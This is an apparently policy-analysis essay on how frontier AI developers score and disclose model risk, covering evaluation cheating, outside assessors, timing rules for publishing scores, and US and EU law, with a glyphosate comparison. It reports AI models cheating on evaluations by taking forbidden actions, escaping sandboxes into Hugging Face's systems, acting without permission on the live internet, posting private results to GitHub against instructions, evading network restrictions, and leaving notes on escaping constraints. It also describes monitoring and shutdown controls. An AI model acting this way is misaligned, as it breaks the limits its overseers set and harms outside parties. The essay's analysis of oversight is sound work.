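AISI also found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

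An evaluator has to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 45 succeed honestly, 42 fail and 13 involve cheating. Its success rate is 45% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 52% if those attempts are left out, and 58% if they count as successes. If the threshold is 50%, the model crosses it unless the evaluator counts cheating as failure.

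METR had a much larger version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Its estimates for Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The estimate is shorter when cheating counts as failure than when it counts as success. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

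The gap would matter a lot if a developer or regulator attached a rule to the measurement. Under the LessWrong proposal described earlier, an independent body would call a halt at two-month tasks, or about 350 hours of full-time work. METR's lowest estimate puts Sol at 3% of that threshold, and its highest at more than three-quarters. Being independent would not help the body choose between these estimates.

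Whether an attempt that breaks the rules should count as a success depends on what the threshold measures. If a coding model finds the answer key and copies it, it hasn't shown that it can do the task, so a test of research ability should count the attempt as a failure. If a model breaks into the practice network by a forbidden route, it has still shown that it can break in, so a cybersecurity test should count the attempt as a success and record the broken rule separately as a failure of behaviour. An outside reviewer should ask the developer for the results scored both ways, and for evidence that the developer chose its scoring method before seeing them.

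### Embedded assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026, giving them much deeper access than pre-release testers had. ITPro reported that, depending on the assessment, the organisations can use unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and talk to the researchers responsible.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Terms |
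|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed scope. A second assessment, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
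| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo has the most detailed brief. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Checking the first and third claims requires access to training records and internal logs.

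OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information supports a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects what readers can judge. The attestation rule described earlier is stricter, and could prevent Apollo's reports from including a researcher's account of managers setting aside a worrying test.

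Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. After Anthropic pledged in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The assessors who arrived in November have short contracts, no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and limits on whom they can speak to. OpenAI also concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the work with METR is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

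Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already made his promise. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI reportedly fired the three over how they shared information with outside collaborators, which could make other employees wary of speaking to assessors.

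OpenAI calls this the first phase and says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations and thinks the work is valuable if it leads to something broader. That seems fair, since few companies in any industry let critics examine unreleased products.

For official scores, the more serious gap is in what the assessments cover. All four concern alignment, safeguards or the workings of models during training. None evaluates whether OpenAI has assigned the right capability level, and Mowshowitz notes that none checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The assessors could finish their work successfully without learning whether Astra's score in AI self-improvement should be High. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to filling this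 gap, since it would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

Anthropic made its pledge on access before OpenAI did. The July 2026 version of its policy predates the pledge and has outsiders read and criticise reports, but gives them no right to run tests inside the company. A fair comparison of the two companies will depend on the terms Anthropic gives its evaluators, especially whether they may examine a conclusion that a model is below a threshold.

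#### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. As passed, the act did not require an audit. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that outsiders had played almost no part, and readers could then give its risk score less weight.

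### Accepting a developer's own data

Outsiders cannot repeat every test a developer runs, but they could spot-check the results. For example, Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, has long accepted manufacturers' own predictions in its pedestrian tests and checked a random sample of them.

The programme divides the front of a car into a grid of points where a pedestrian's head might strike. The manufacturer predicts how badly a head would be injured at each point, using a standard measure based on how sharply the head slows down. Each prediction earns points:

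| Predicted injury value | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 650 | 1 |
| 650 to below 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 to below 1,350 | 0.5 |
| 1,350 to below 1,700 | 0.25 |
| 1,700 or more | 0 |

Euro NCAP then picks ten points at random, in proportion to the predicted results, and fires a dummy head at each. The manufacturer can pay for up to ten more tests. A 10% tolerance allows for variation between impacts, so a point predicted to measure between 650 and 1,000 keeps its score if the measured value is 1,080. Euro NCAP divides the score from the real impacts by the score the manufacturer predicted for the same points. It then multiplies the manufacturer's other predictions by this correction factor.

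Suppose the manufacturer predicted a total score of 8 for the ten chosen points, and four of them turn out one band worse. The measured total is 7, so the factor is 7 divided by 8, or 0.875. If the manufacturer claimed 120 points for the whole car, it gets 105.

The manufacturer does not know which points Euro NCAP will test, so exaggerating the prediction for any point is risky. If it had exaggerated 18 of 180 predictions, ten random tests would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. The penalty also applies to the untested predictions.

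An AI developer could submit to the same procedure. Astra found 32 of the 41 bugs in OpenAI's test of research skill, which kept it below the mark for High. An outside evaluator could repeat the test on ten of the 41 bugs, chosen at random. If OpenAI had recorded eight successes among those ten and the evaluator got nine, the correction factor would be 1.125 and the corrected total would be 36 bugs, or 88%.

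A car manufacturer gains from a test result that is too good, whereas an AI developer that wants to avoid a higher risk level gains from one that is too low. The evaluator would therefore have to use better tools and more time to try to raise the model's score, instead of repeating the developer's procedure. Ten tasks are also too few when a score lies near a threshold, because one extra success moved the total by four bugs.

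A more basic difference is that Euro NCAP writes the test. It decides where the grid lies and what counts as a serious injury, and the manufacturer only supplies predictions. OpenAI chooses its own tasks, sets the score required for each risk level and decides how much weight the test gets. Random checks would show whether it had reported its results accurately, but the tasks could still be poor evidence of the danger. To copy Euro NCAP's approach properly, an outside body would have to own a large, secret collection of tasks and replace those that leak or become too easy.

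### Whether a score should wait for validation

Validation takes time, so requiring it before any score change would delay warnings. After the first break-in in the earlier example, the company estimated a 40% chance that its model had passed the threshold, and it considered a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose both kinds of harm build up steadily while the outsiders work. If the company raises the score during that time, the expected harm is 0.6 units (a 60% chance of a false alarm, counted as one unit). If it leaves the score alone, the expected harm is 1.6 units (a 40% chance of a missed danger, counted as four units), which is more than twice as much.

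On 1 September, OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that Astra met the Critical threshold. AISI announced its Zero Energy result on 1 December. If OpenAI had needed that result before changing the score, Astra would have been on sale for almost three months with the same risk level as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer should therefore be able to raise a score on its own evidence and let outsiders check it afterwards. If the developer wants to lower a score, or concludes that a new model falls just below a threshold, it makes sense to keep the higher level until an outside evaluator has run its own tests. An error in either case would benefit the developer and leave the public with less protection. The developer can keep working under the stricter safeguards in the meantime, so the delay costs it money but does not reduce the public's protection.

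The strongest argument against this rule is that outside testing can itself cause harm. In one evaluation that began in July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of them, a model acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity filters AISI had switched off. OpenAI learned of this on 3 August, nine days after the evaluation started.

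Models near the Critical threshold most need outside testing, but they are also the most dangerous to test. If a developer sends such a model to four organisations, the model could escape by getting through any one organisation's defences, and the weakest may belong to a small non-profit. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls. Having assessors work inside the developer's own secure systems would reduce the danger further, but the developer would then control their equipment.

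Outsiders also need enough time. In the Zero Energy test, Astra's median run cost $429 and lasted 42.6 hours, so an evaluator could afford many runs but would need nearly two days for a typical one. A team with three days, as Apollo had, could watch one typical run from start to finish but would have little time left to find and fix a fault like the misconfigured router and try again.

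## Whether scores should change only when a model is released

Outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, and the developer usually publishes the model's score on release day. By then the company with the practice network may have known about the break-in for months. Its staff may have been using the model for most of that time, while the public could see scores only for older models.

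### Three timing rules

Under a release rule, a developer publishes a new score only when it releases a model. Under a calendar rule, it reviews its scores on fixed dates and publishes any changes. Under a finding rule, it has to publish a new score within a set time after a result that meets a stated condition, whatever its plans for the model.

Suppose the testers see the break-in on 1 March and the company decides on 15 March that the result justifies a higher score. Staff start using the model on 1 April, the next scheduled report is due on 1 June, and the company releases the model on 1 September.

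| Rule | The public learns of the higher score | Days since the test | Days of internal use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 September | 184 | 153 |
| Calendar | 1 June | 92 | 61 |
| Finding, with 30 days to publish after the company's decision | 14 April | 44 | 13 |

Under the release rule, the public never learns the score if the company cancels the release in August. The public also never learns the score of a model that the company builds only for its own use.

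OpenAI's written commitment is closest to a release rule. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, and the framework limits this promise to "major deployments". Internal work can start much earlier, because OpenAI begins preparing safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI can therefore treat a model as Critical for months without having to tell anyone outside the company. Its public notice about Astra in August 2026 went further than its policy required.

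The three rules also apply to models that have already been released. If better tools reveal that one of these models has crossed a threshold, waiting for the next release would leave the wrong score in place while people use the model. Even someone who favours the release rule should want that score changed at once, so the remaining disagreement is about unreleased models.

### Exposure before release

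One argument for changing scores only when a model is released is that the public is not exposed to the model before then. Until its release, customers cannot misuse it or act on a warning about it. Two OpenAI models were test cases for this argument in 2026.

#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models with deliberately reduced safeguards. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face's systems, where they gained access to some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days but did not know which model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

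On 21 July OpenAI said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later, OpenAI (2026) described the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that this prototype was the main driver of the incident and was comparable in scale to Sol.

OpenAI published Sol's cybersecurity level, which was High, and repeated it in a statement quoted by SecurityBrief Asia. It does not seem to have published a level for the prototype, before the incident or since. Under a rule that tied scores to releases, OpenAI would never have needed to, because it never planned to release the prototype.

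The incident shows that a model can put outsiders at risk before it is released. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

It is less clear that a public score would have helped. Sol took part even though its level had been published. The immediate problem was weak containment, and Hugging Face could not have fixed OpenAI's sandbox even if it had known that the prototype was rated High or Critical. If the prototype was only somewhat more capable than Sol, it might also have been rated High, and a new score would have added little to what the public knew.

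There is better evidence that an early determination inside the company mattered. At the time of the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model used tools. When the company concluded in August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. The provisional score thus led OpenAI to give an unreleased model the closer monitoring that the prototype had lacked. Publication then let outsiders ask whether the new controls were adequate.

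#### The paused long-horizon model

The other model, which OpenAI had built for long tasks, made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematical ability. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn the model from internal use over safety concerns. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that in one incident the model posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a code-sharing website, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI recorded the misbehaviour, improved its safeguards and let its staff use the model again.

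The harm was minor, but the model had again acted outside the company before any release. OpenAI had publicised the model's mathematics about two months before it disclosed the safety problem, which it did at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident. No risk level for this model seems to have been public either.

Updating scores whenever there is a new finding might not have changed that, because OpenAI's levels measure capability and the failure was in behaviour. The case supports prompt incident reports more strongly than it supports an earlier score.

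#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident suggests that it no longer considers the time before release safe. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it ten days later, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

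On 20 September a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

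Better controls of this kind strengthen the case for waiting until release, because they reduce the harm a model can do to outsiders before then. But they work only if OpenAI notices the problem, and they do not address every danger.

#### Theft and AI-assisted research

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that tests just before release come too late for some risks. Someone can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse a powerful model, and the model may take harmful actions while staff are using it. METR wanted developers to assess these dangers earlier, including before internal use, and to be more open about the models they had.

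Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) focused on AI that helps build better AI. A company could use its best model to develop the next one faster, and that model would then speed up the work further. Outsiders would see only the older products and could badly misjudge how fast the company was moving. Apollo warned that people might lose control of this process, or a small group could use it to gain great power, before governments had time to react.

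Part of this scenario was realistic by mid-2026. Transformer reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A model that writes such code could introduce errors into experiments or hide inconvenient results, and researchers might not notice, because nobody knows in advance what the right result is. Transformer also cited a Reuters report that one internal model had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape OpenAI's constraints.

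| Danger | When it begins | What a release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | At release | Nearly all the exposure |
| Theft of the weights | When a capable model exists | Little, unless the company releases the weights |
| Harmful actions by the model | When it first uses tools, including in tests | Many more users and situations |
| Sabotage or rapid acceleration of AI research | When staff rely on the model for research | Little |

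A defender of the release rule can still argue that internal use is much smaller in scale than public use. Suppose a day of internal use carries 2% of the misuse risk of a day on the market. The 153 days of internal use in the earlier example would then carry about as much misuse risk as the first three days after release. If customers' misuse were the only danger, waiting until release to change the score would do the public little harm.

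The same reply fails for AI self-improvement, because most of the danger comes from use inside the company. If a developer waits until a release to publish a higher self-improvement score, the process it is reporting may have started months earlier. The case for waiting therefore depends on the kind of danger, and it is weakest when the developer is the model's most important user.

### Checkpoints that change

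A developer may also object that an early score describes a model that will soon change. The version that broke into the practice network in March may have had five more months of training by September. If the company announces a score for each important checkpoint, readers may not know which score applies to the product they eventually use.

Developers already accept that early tests are informative. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation during training, as well as before and after deployment, among the features these policies share.

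A developer can raise a score early with some confidence but should be slow to offer early reassurance. Further training usually makes a model more capable, so if a checkpoint has crossed a threshold, later versions probably will too, but a checkpoint below the threshold is weak evidence of how the finished model will perform.

Capability sometimes falls, for example when a company makes a smaller and cheaper version of a model or trains it to refuse more requests. A company may also abandon an experimental version that nobody uses outside a sandbox. Publishing scores for dozens of such versions would confuse readers and waste the testers' time.

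The company could avoid most of this by announcing a level only when one of its models first reaches it. It would not need to name the checkpoint. If the company said that at least one of its unreleased models may be Critical, that statement would remain true even if it retrained the model the next week, and it could score the finished model separately later.

### The version that people use

At release, a developer can test the version it is about to sell, which it could not do six months earlier if that version did not yet exist.

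Even tests at release may not match the product. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the effectiveness of the final configuration of GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model. This left more doubt about the safeguards than about the model's capability. OpenAI also bases its capability scores on a refusal-free version that customers never use. After release, new tools or further training can change the product again.

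A developer should still test the version it intends to release and use the result to confirm or replace the early score. But staff are already using the March version in April, and that use carries risks, such as the model attacking systems outside the company. Assessing those risks requires testing the March version, because a test of the September version would come too late.

### Rivals and attackers

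Early publication could also help rivals and thieves. A rival that learns of a breakthrough may speed up its own work. Thieves learn which company has a model worth stealing, possibly before the company has finished protecting it.

The effect on rivals depends on how much the developer publishes. Publishing a level such as Critical shows rivals that something is possible but not how to build it. OpenAI's August notice about Astra was this kind of disclosure. Companies also often reveal what unreleased models can do when it suits them. In May, OpenAI publicized its long-horizon model's mathematics, which gave rivals a similar signal without any of the safety information.

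The concern about theft is harder to dismiss. If a company announces that it has a Critical model and that its security work will take six weeks, it tells thieves when to attack. Governments with large spying operations probably watch the leading developers anyway, but the announcement might alert less capable groups that the model is worth trying to steal.

A short delay can deal with this risk without tying publication to a release. The company could restrict the model at once, inform the relevant government agency in confidence, and publish the level as soon as the most urgent protections are in place, or after 30 days at the latest. Without a limit, a developer could always argue that more secrecy would be safer. If the company still cannot protect the model after 30 days, it should probably stop using it, which would also make announcing the level less dangerous.

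### A clear moment for accountability

Model releases are public, so a rule that ties score changes to releases lets a journalist or regulator check whether a company has published its score on time without access to internal records. They couldn't do this if the rule depended on when a tester first noticed a worrying result, because outsiders can't see when that happens.

In 2025 three developers missed even this visible deadline. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February but published its system card on 25 February, when it widened access. OpenAI includes deep research among the releases with which it published its safety findings. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in late March and published its model card, a comparable document, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card six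 weeks later.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. The company told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. A developer can therefore comply with a release rule partly by choosing what counts as a release or a frontier model.

Defenders of release dates can cite this history in their favor. Critics noticed each missing document because they could see that the model was available. Under a finding rule, a company could miss its deadline by six weeks without anyone outside knowing there had been a deadline. This is a serious advantage of release dates, and a finding rule cannot fully match it. Calendar dates can, because if a report is due on 1 June, anyone can see on 2 June whether the company has published it.

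The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also shows that a company can publish a full assessment of a model without offering the model to everyone. Anthropic published a detailed system card but did not put the model on general sale, and instead gave access to a limited group of organisations for defensive security work. This was still a release, because some outsiders could use the model, so it is not an example of a company publishing its assessment of a purely internal model.

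The five arguments together make a good case for a thorough check at every release, but they give little reason to forbid score changes between releases.

### Anthropic's mixed rule

Anthropic combines all three kinds of timing. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication.

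The report covers every model that the public can use on the coverage date. It covers a model in internal use only if Anthropic has determined, by publication, that the model's risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those in an earlier Risk Report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

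Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any of those already analysed models. In the second case, it has 30 days from the determination to publish.

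#### How old a report can become

Suppose Anthropic publishes a report whose coverage date is 30 days before publication, then takes the full six months to publish the next one. Just before the next report appears, the information in the first is about seven months old.

Capabilities can change a great deal in that time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months.

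| Time between reports | Coverage date | Greatest age of the information | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Day of publication | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 30 days earlier | 4 months | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | Day of publication | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 30 days earlier | 7 months | 3.4 times |

The calculation shows only how far a report may fall behind if the trend continues and Anthropic publishes no update in between. A model that can complete tasks 3.4 times as long is not necessarily 3.4 times as dangerous.

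The coverage date is new. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, required Anthropic to cover the models that were public when the report came out, so the longest delay was six months. The company added the coverage date because it wanted thorough reports and found it hard to include very recent changes at short notice. That is a reasonable trade-off if the updates between reports cover the important changes.

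The updates leave gaps for internal models because the 30-day rule covers only misalignment and automated research. If Anthropic found that an internal model could help a team design a new biological weapon, the rule would not by itself require an update until the company deployed the model publicly. A break-in to the practice network would also not require one unless Anthropic concluded that it significantly increased the risk from misalignment or automated research.

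The next Risk Report partly makes up for this. In it, Anthropic must review each decision since the last report to start using a model internally, if the report covers that model and the decision would otherwise go unreviewed. The company must also judge whether each decision still looks reasonable given later information. This helps hold Anthropic to account, but by then staff may have been using the model for months.

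#### When the 30 days begin

The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from the test that led to it. If testers see an alarming result on 1 March and the company makes its determination on 15 March, it must publish by 14 April. If it studies the result and makes its determination on 1 June, the deadline becomes 1 July, 122 days after the test. The policy doesn't limit how long the company may study a result before making a determination.

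Anthropic has good reason not to start a deadline after every alarming result, since many would be false alarms. Deciding whether a risk "significantly exceeds" earlier ones also takes judgement, especially when the threshold concerns the pace of research rather than performance on a single test.

But a company that dislikes the likely answer can delay it by continuing to study the question, without lying to anyone. Two deadlines would reduce this problem. The company would decide in advance which results count as an alert. Within 30 days of an alert, it would have to publish either a provisional score or a reasoned finding that the model is below the threshold. The final determination would have a later deadline. For the practice network, the first deadline would be 31 March, a day before staff started using the model.

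Outsiders still couldn't see this deadline, so a calendar report would remain useful. Each report could list the alerts since the last one, with the dates of each test and the company's response. Readers would learn about delays afterwards, and staff who knew of an unlisted alert could report a clear violation.

### OpenAI's deadlines for incidents

OpenAI has already adopted a rule triggered by findings rather than model releases, though for a different kind of information. On 16 September 2026 it published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour during training and evaluation, and said it would disclose such incidents more systematically. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the policy covers models from development and testing through deployment, and that an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm.

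Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then sort it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which cites Axios, OpenAI will disclose cases that are ready within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly when they involve other companies.

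These deadlines are far shorter than the ten or more weeks OpenAI took over the GitHub incident. The earliest of the six incidents in September dated back to the previous October. But the policy has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because OpenAI decides which cases need a larger investigation. The most serious cases, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, are the most likely to have no fixed deadline.

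An incident report does not change an official score. Deciding whether a model has reached Critical is harder than describing what it did on a particular day, so OpenAI could not simply apply a six-day limit to its risk levels. But the policy weakens the objection that publishing information about unreleased models is impractical, because one of the September reports was about an unreleased model in the Astra family. OpenAI could use the same process for capability results, with a short deadline for a provisional score and more time for the final one.

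### What the law requires

Lawmakers have also combined the three kinds of timing, but they mostly call for public documents only when a model is released. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

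| | At release | On a calendar | After a finding or incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public report, with summaries of risk assessments from large developers | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Report to the state on the most serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market | Update at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | Update if the developer has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds |
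| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Rules on internal use close to California's | Report to the state within 72 hours |

California's law deals with internal use most directly. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. Transformer reported that an earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but companies opposed that requirement and lawmakers dropped it. One adviser at the office reviews the summaries, and the law sets no minimum standard for their quality. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said that outsiders could not know what companies filed.

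The incident rules don't fill the gap. Most of California's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argued that even the Hugging Face break-in was apparently not a reportable incident under California, New York or Illinois law.

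The EU Code goes further once a model is released. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reported that OpenAI had committed to considering, at least every six months, whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This comes close to a finding rule for released models, although the full reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

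None of these laws would have required the company with the practice network to tell the public about its higher score before 1 September. California might have received a confidential summary in the spring or summer if the company had assessed the risk of internal use and included the break-in. In the EU, the Model Report would have been due before the model went on the market.

Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own safety plan. They could therefore enforce a finding rule in the plan, but could not object if the plan had none. New York could act sooner, because its Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations under the RAISE Act. Those regulations could specify what companies must report about internal models, including the dates of the test, the determination and the first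 internal use.

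## Whether unpublished results may count and must be disclosed

A company that reports its internal results to New York or California may still publish none of them. People who object to scores based on unpublished results may want the company to disregard a result until outsiders can read it, or they may accept the company using it immediately as long as it then publishes it.

An admission rule determines which results may affect a score. A public-only rule is an admission rule that allows only results outsiders can read. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish any result that has affected a score. The company with the practice network would have to publish the break-in before raising its score under a public-only rule, but a disclosure duty would let it raise the score that day and publish the result later.

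OpenAI's statement about Astra on 7 August 2026 would have broken a rule that only public results may count, because the company acted on evaluations that nobody outside it could read. The statement would have met a duty to disclose the results only if that duty allowed a delay of about four weeks, since OpenAI published them with the release in September.

### Glyphosate and the public-only rule

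Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers. In 2015, two public bodies with different rules about which evidence they could consider assessed whether it causes cancer, and they disagreed.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, considers only publicly available studies, including published papers, papers that a journal has accepted and government documents. In March 2015 its panel of 17 scientists rated glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans", the second-highest of IARC's categories. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people. EFSA had read the published literature as well as unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to get the chemical approved.

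#### The studies of people

Most of the human evidence came from case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with a disease, and similar people without it, about their past. IARC's panel pooled six studies of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and five of them were case-control studies. People who had used glyphosate had about 1.3 times the risk of people who hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.65. The panel called this "limited" evidence because chance or bias could explain the link. For example, people with lymphoma may try harder than healthy people to remember which chemicals they used.

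The sixth study, the Agricultural Health Study, avoided that problem. It surveys farmers and other licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina about their work, then follows them to see who falls ill. In its 2005 results, glyphosate users had an estimated 1.1 times the risk of other participants, but there were only 92 cases of the lymphoma, and the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 1.9.

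By 2015 the researchers had data on many more cases, but IARC's rule excluded the data because they were unpublished. Aaron Blair, a scientist from the US National Cancer Institute who chaired IARC's panel, had worked on the study and knew that the newer data showed no link. According to a 2017 report by the journalist Kate Kelland, Blair said under oath that these data would have made IARC less likely to reach its conclusion.

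*Glyphosate Use and Cancer Incidence in the Agricultural Health Study* (Andreotti et al., 2018) reported the longer follow-up. It covered 54,251 people, about 83% of whom had used glyphosate, and included 575 cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The heaviest users' risk of this lymphoma was 0.87 times that of people who had never used glyphosate (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). Their risk of one type of leukaemia was 2.44 times as high as that of never-users, but chance could explain the difference (confidence interval 0.94 to 6.32).

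IARC might still have reached the same rating with these data. If the panel had downgraded the human evidence, glyphosate would normally have dropped one category, to "possibly carcinogenic". But the panel also relied on tumours in animals and signs that glyphosate damages DNA, and IARC can keep a chemical in the higher category if the evidence about how it causes cancer is strong enough. The argument continued after the new results were published. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined them with the older studies and estimated that the most exposed people had a 41% higher risk of the lymphoma.

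#### The studies of animals and cells

The rules about which studies could count made more difference to the laboratory evidence. A 2015 review by Greim and colleagues, one of whom worked for Monsanto, covered 14 long-term studies in rats and mice that companies had commissioned. IARC's panel decided it could not evaluate the studies it knew only from this review, because the review and its supplement left out too much detail. EFSA had access to the companies' full reports.

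In 2019, Charles Benbrook made a similar comparison of the genetic damage tests considered by IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had also found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA had relied mostly on unpublished studies from manufacturers, 1% of which found damage, while IARC had relied mostly on published studies, about 70% of which found damage. Benbrook had testified for people suing Monsanto, but the gap is too large for bias in how he handled borderline studies to explain it.

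IARC and EFSA reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. IARC asks whether something can cause cancer at some level of exposure, and it considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA was deciding whether the active ingredient met the legal conditions for approval, and it also set a safe daily intake. Commercial products contain other chemicals that may themselves be harmful, so both bodies could be right about what they assessed.

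| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Studies it admitted | Only those that anyone could read | Published studies and manufacturers' unpublished reports |
| What it assessed | Whether glyphosate, pure or in products, can cause cancer | Whether the pure ingredient meets the conditions for approval, and at what intake |
| What its rule gained | Outsiders could check the evidence for themselves | More animal studies, in much more detail |
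| What its rule lost | The newer farm-worker data and the detail in many industry studies | Outsiders could not check much of the evidence, which came from companies that sold the product |

While the industry data were secret, EFSA lost the chance to have outsiders challenge its analysis. After outsiders obtained some of the data, Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised IARC's panel and also worked for lawyers suing Monsanto, wrote to the European Commission in 2017 that he had found eight significant increases in tumours that the EU's assessments had missed. EFSA disagreed, partly because some increases will appear by chance when researchers compare many kinds of tumour.

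#### What the case implies for AI scores

A rule that counts only published results lets the company control the evidence, because the company decides what to publish. In 2008, Turner and colleagues showed how much this can matter by checking how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36, only three appeared as clearly negative results. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when only 51% had.

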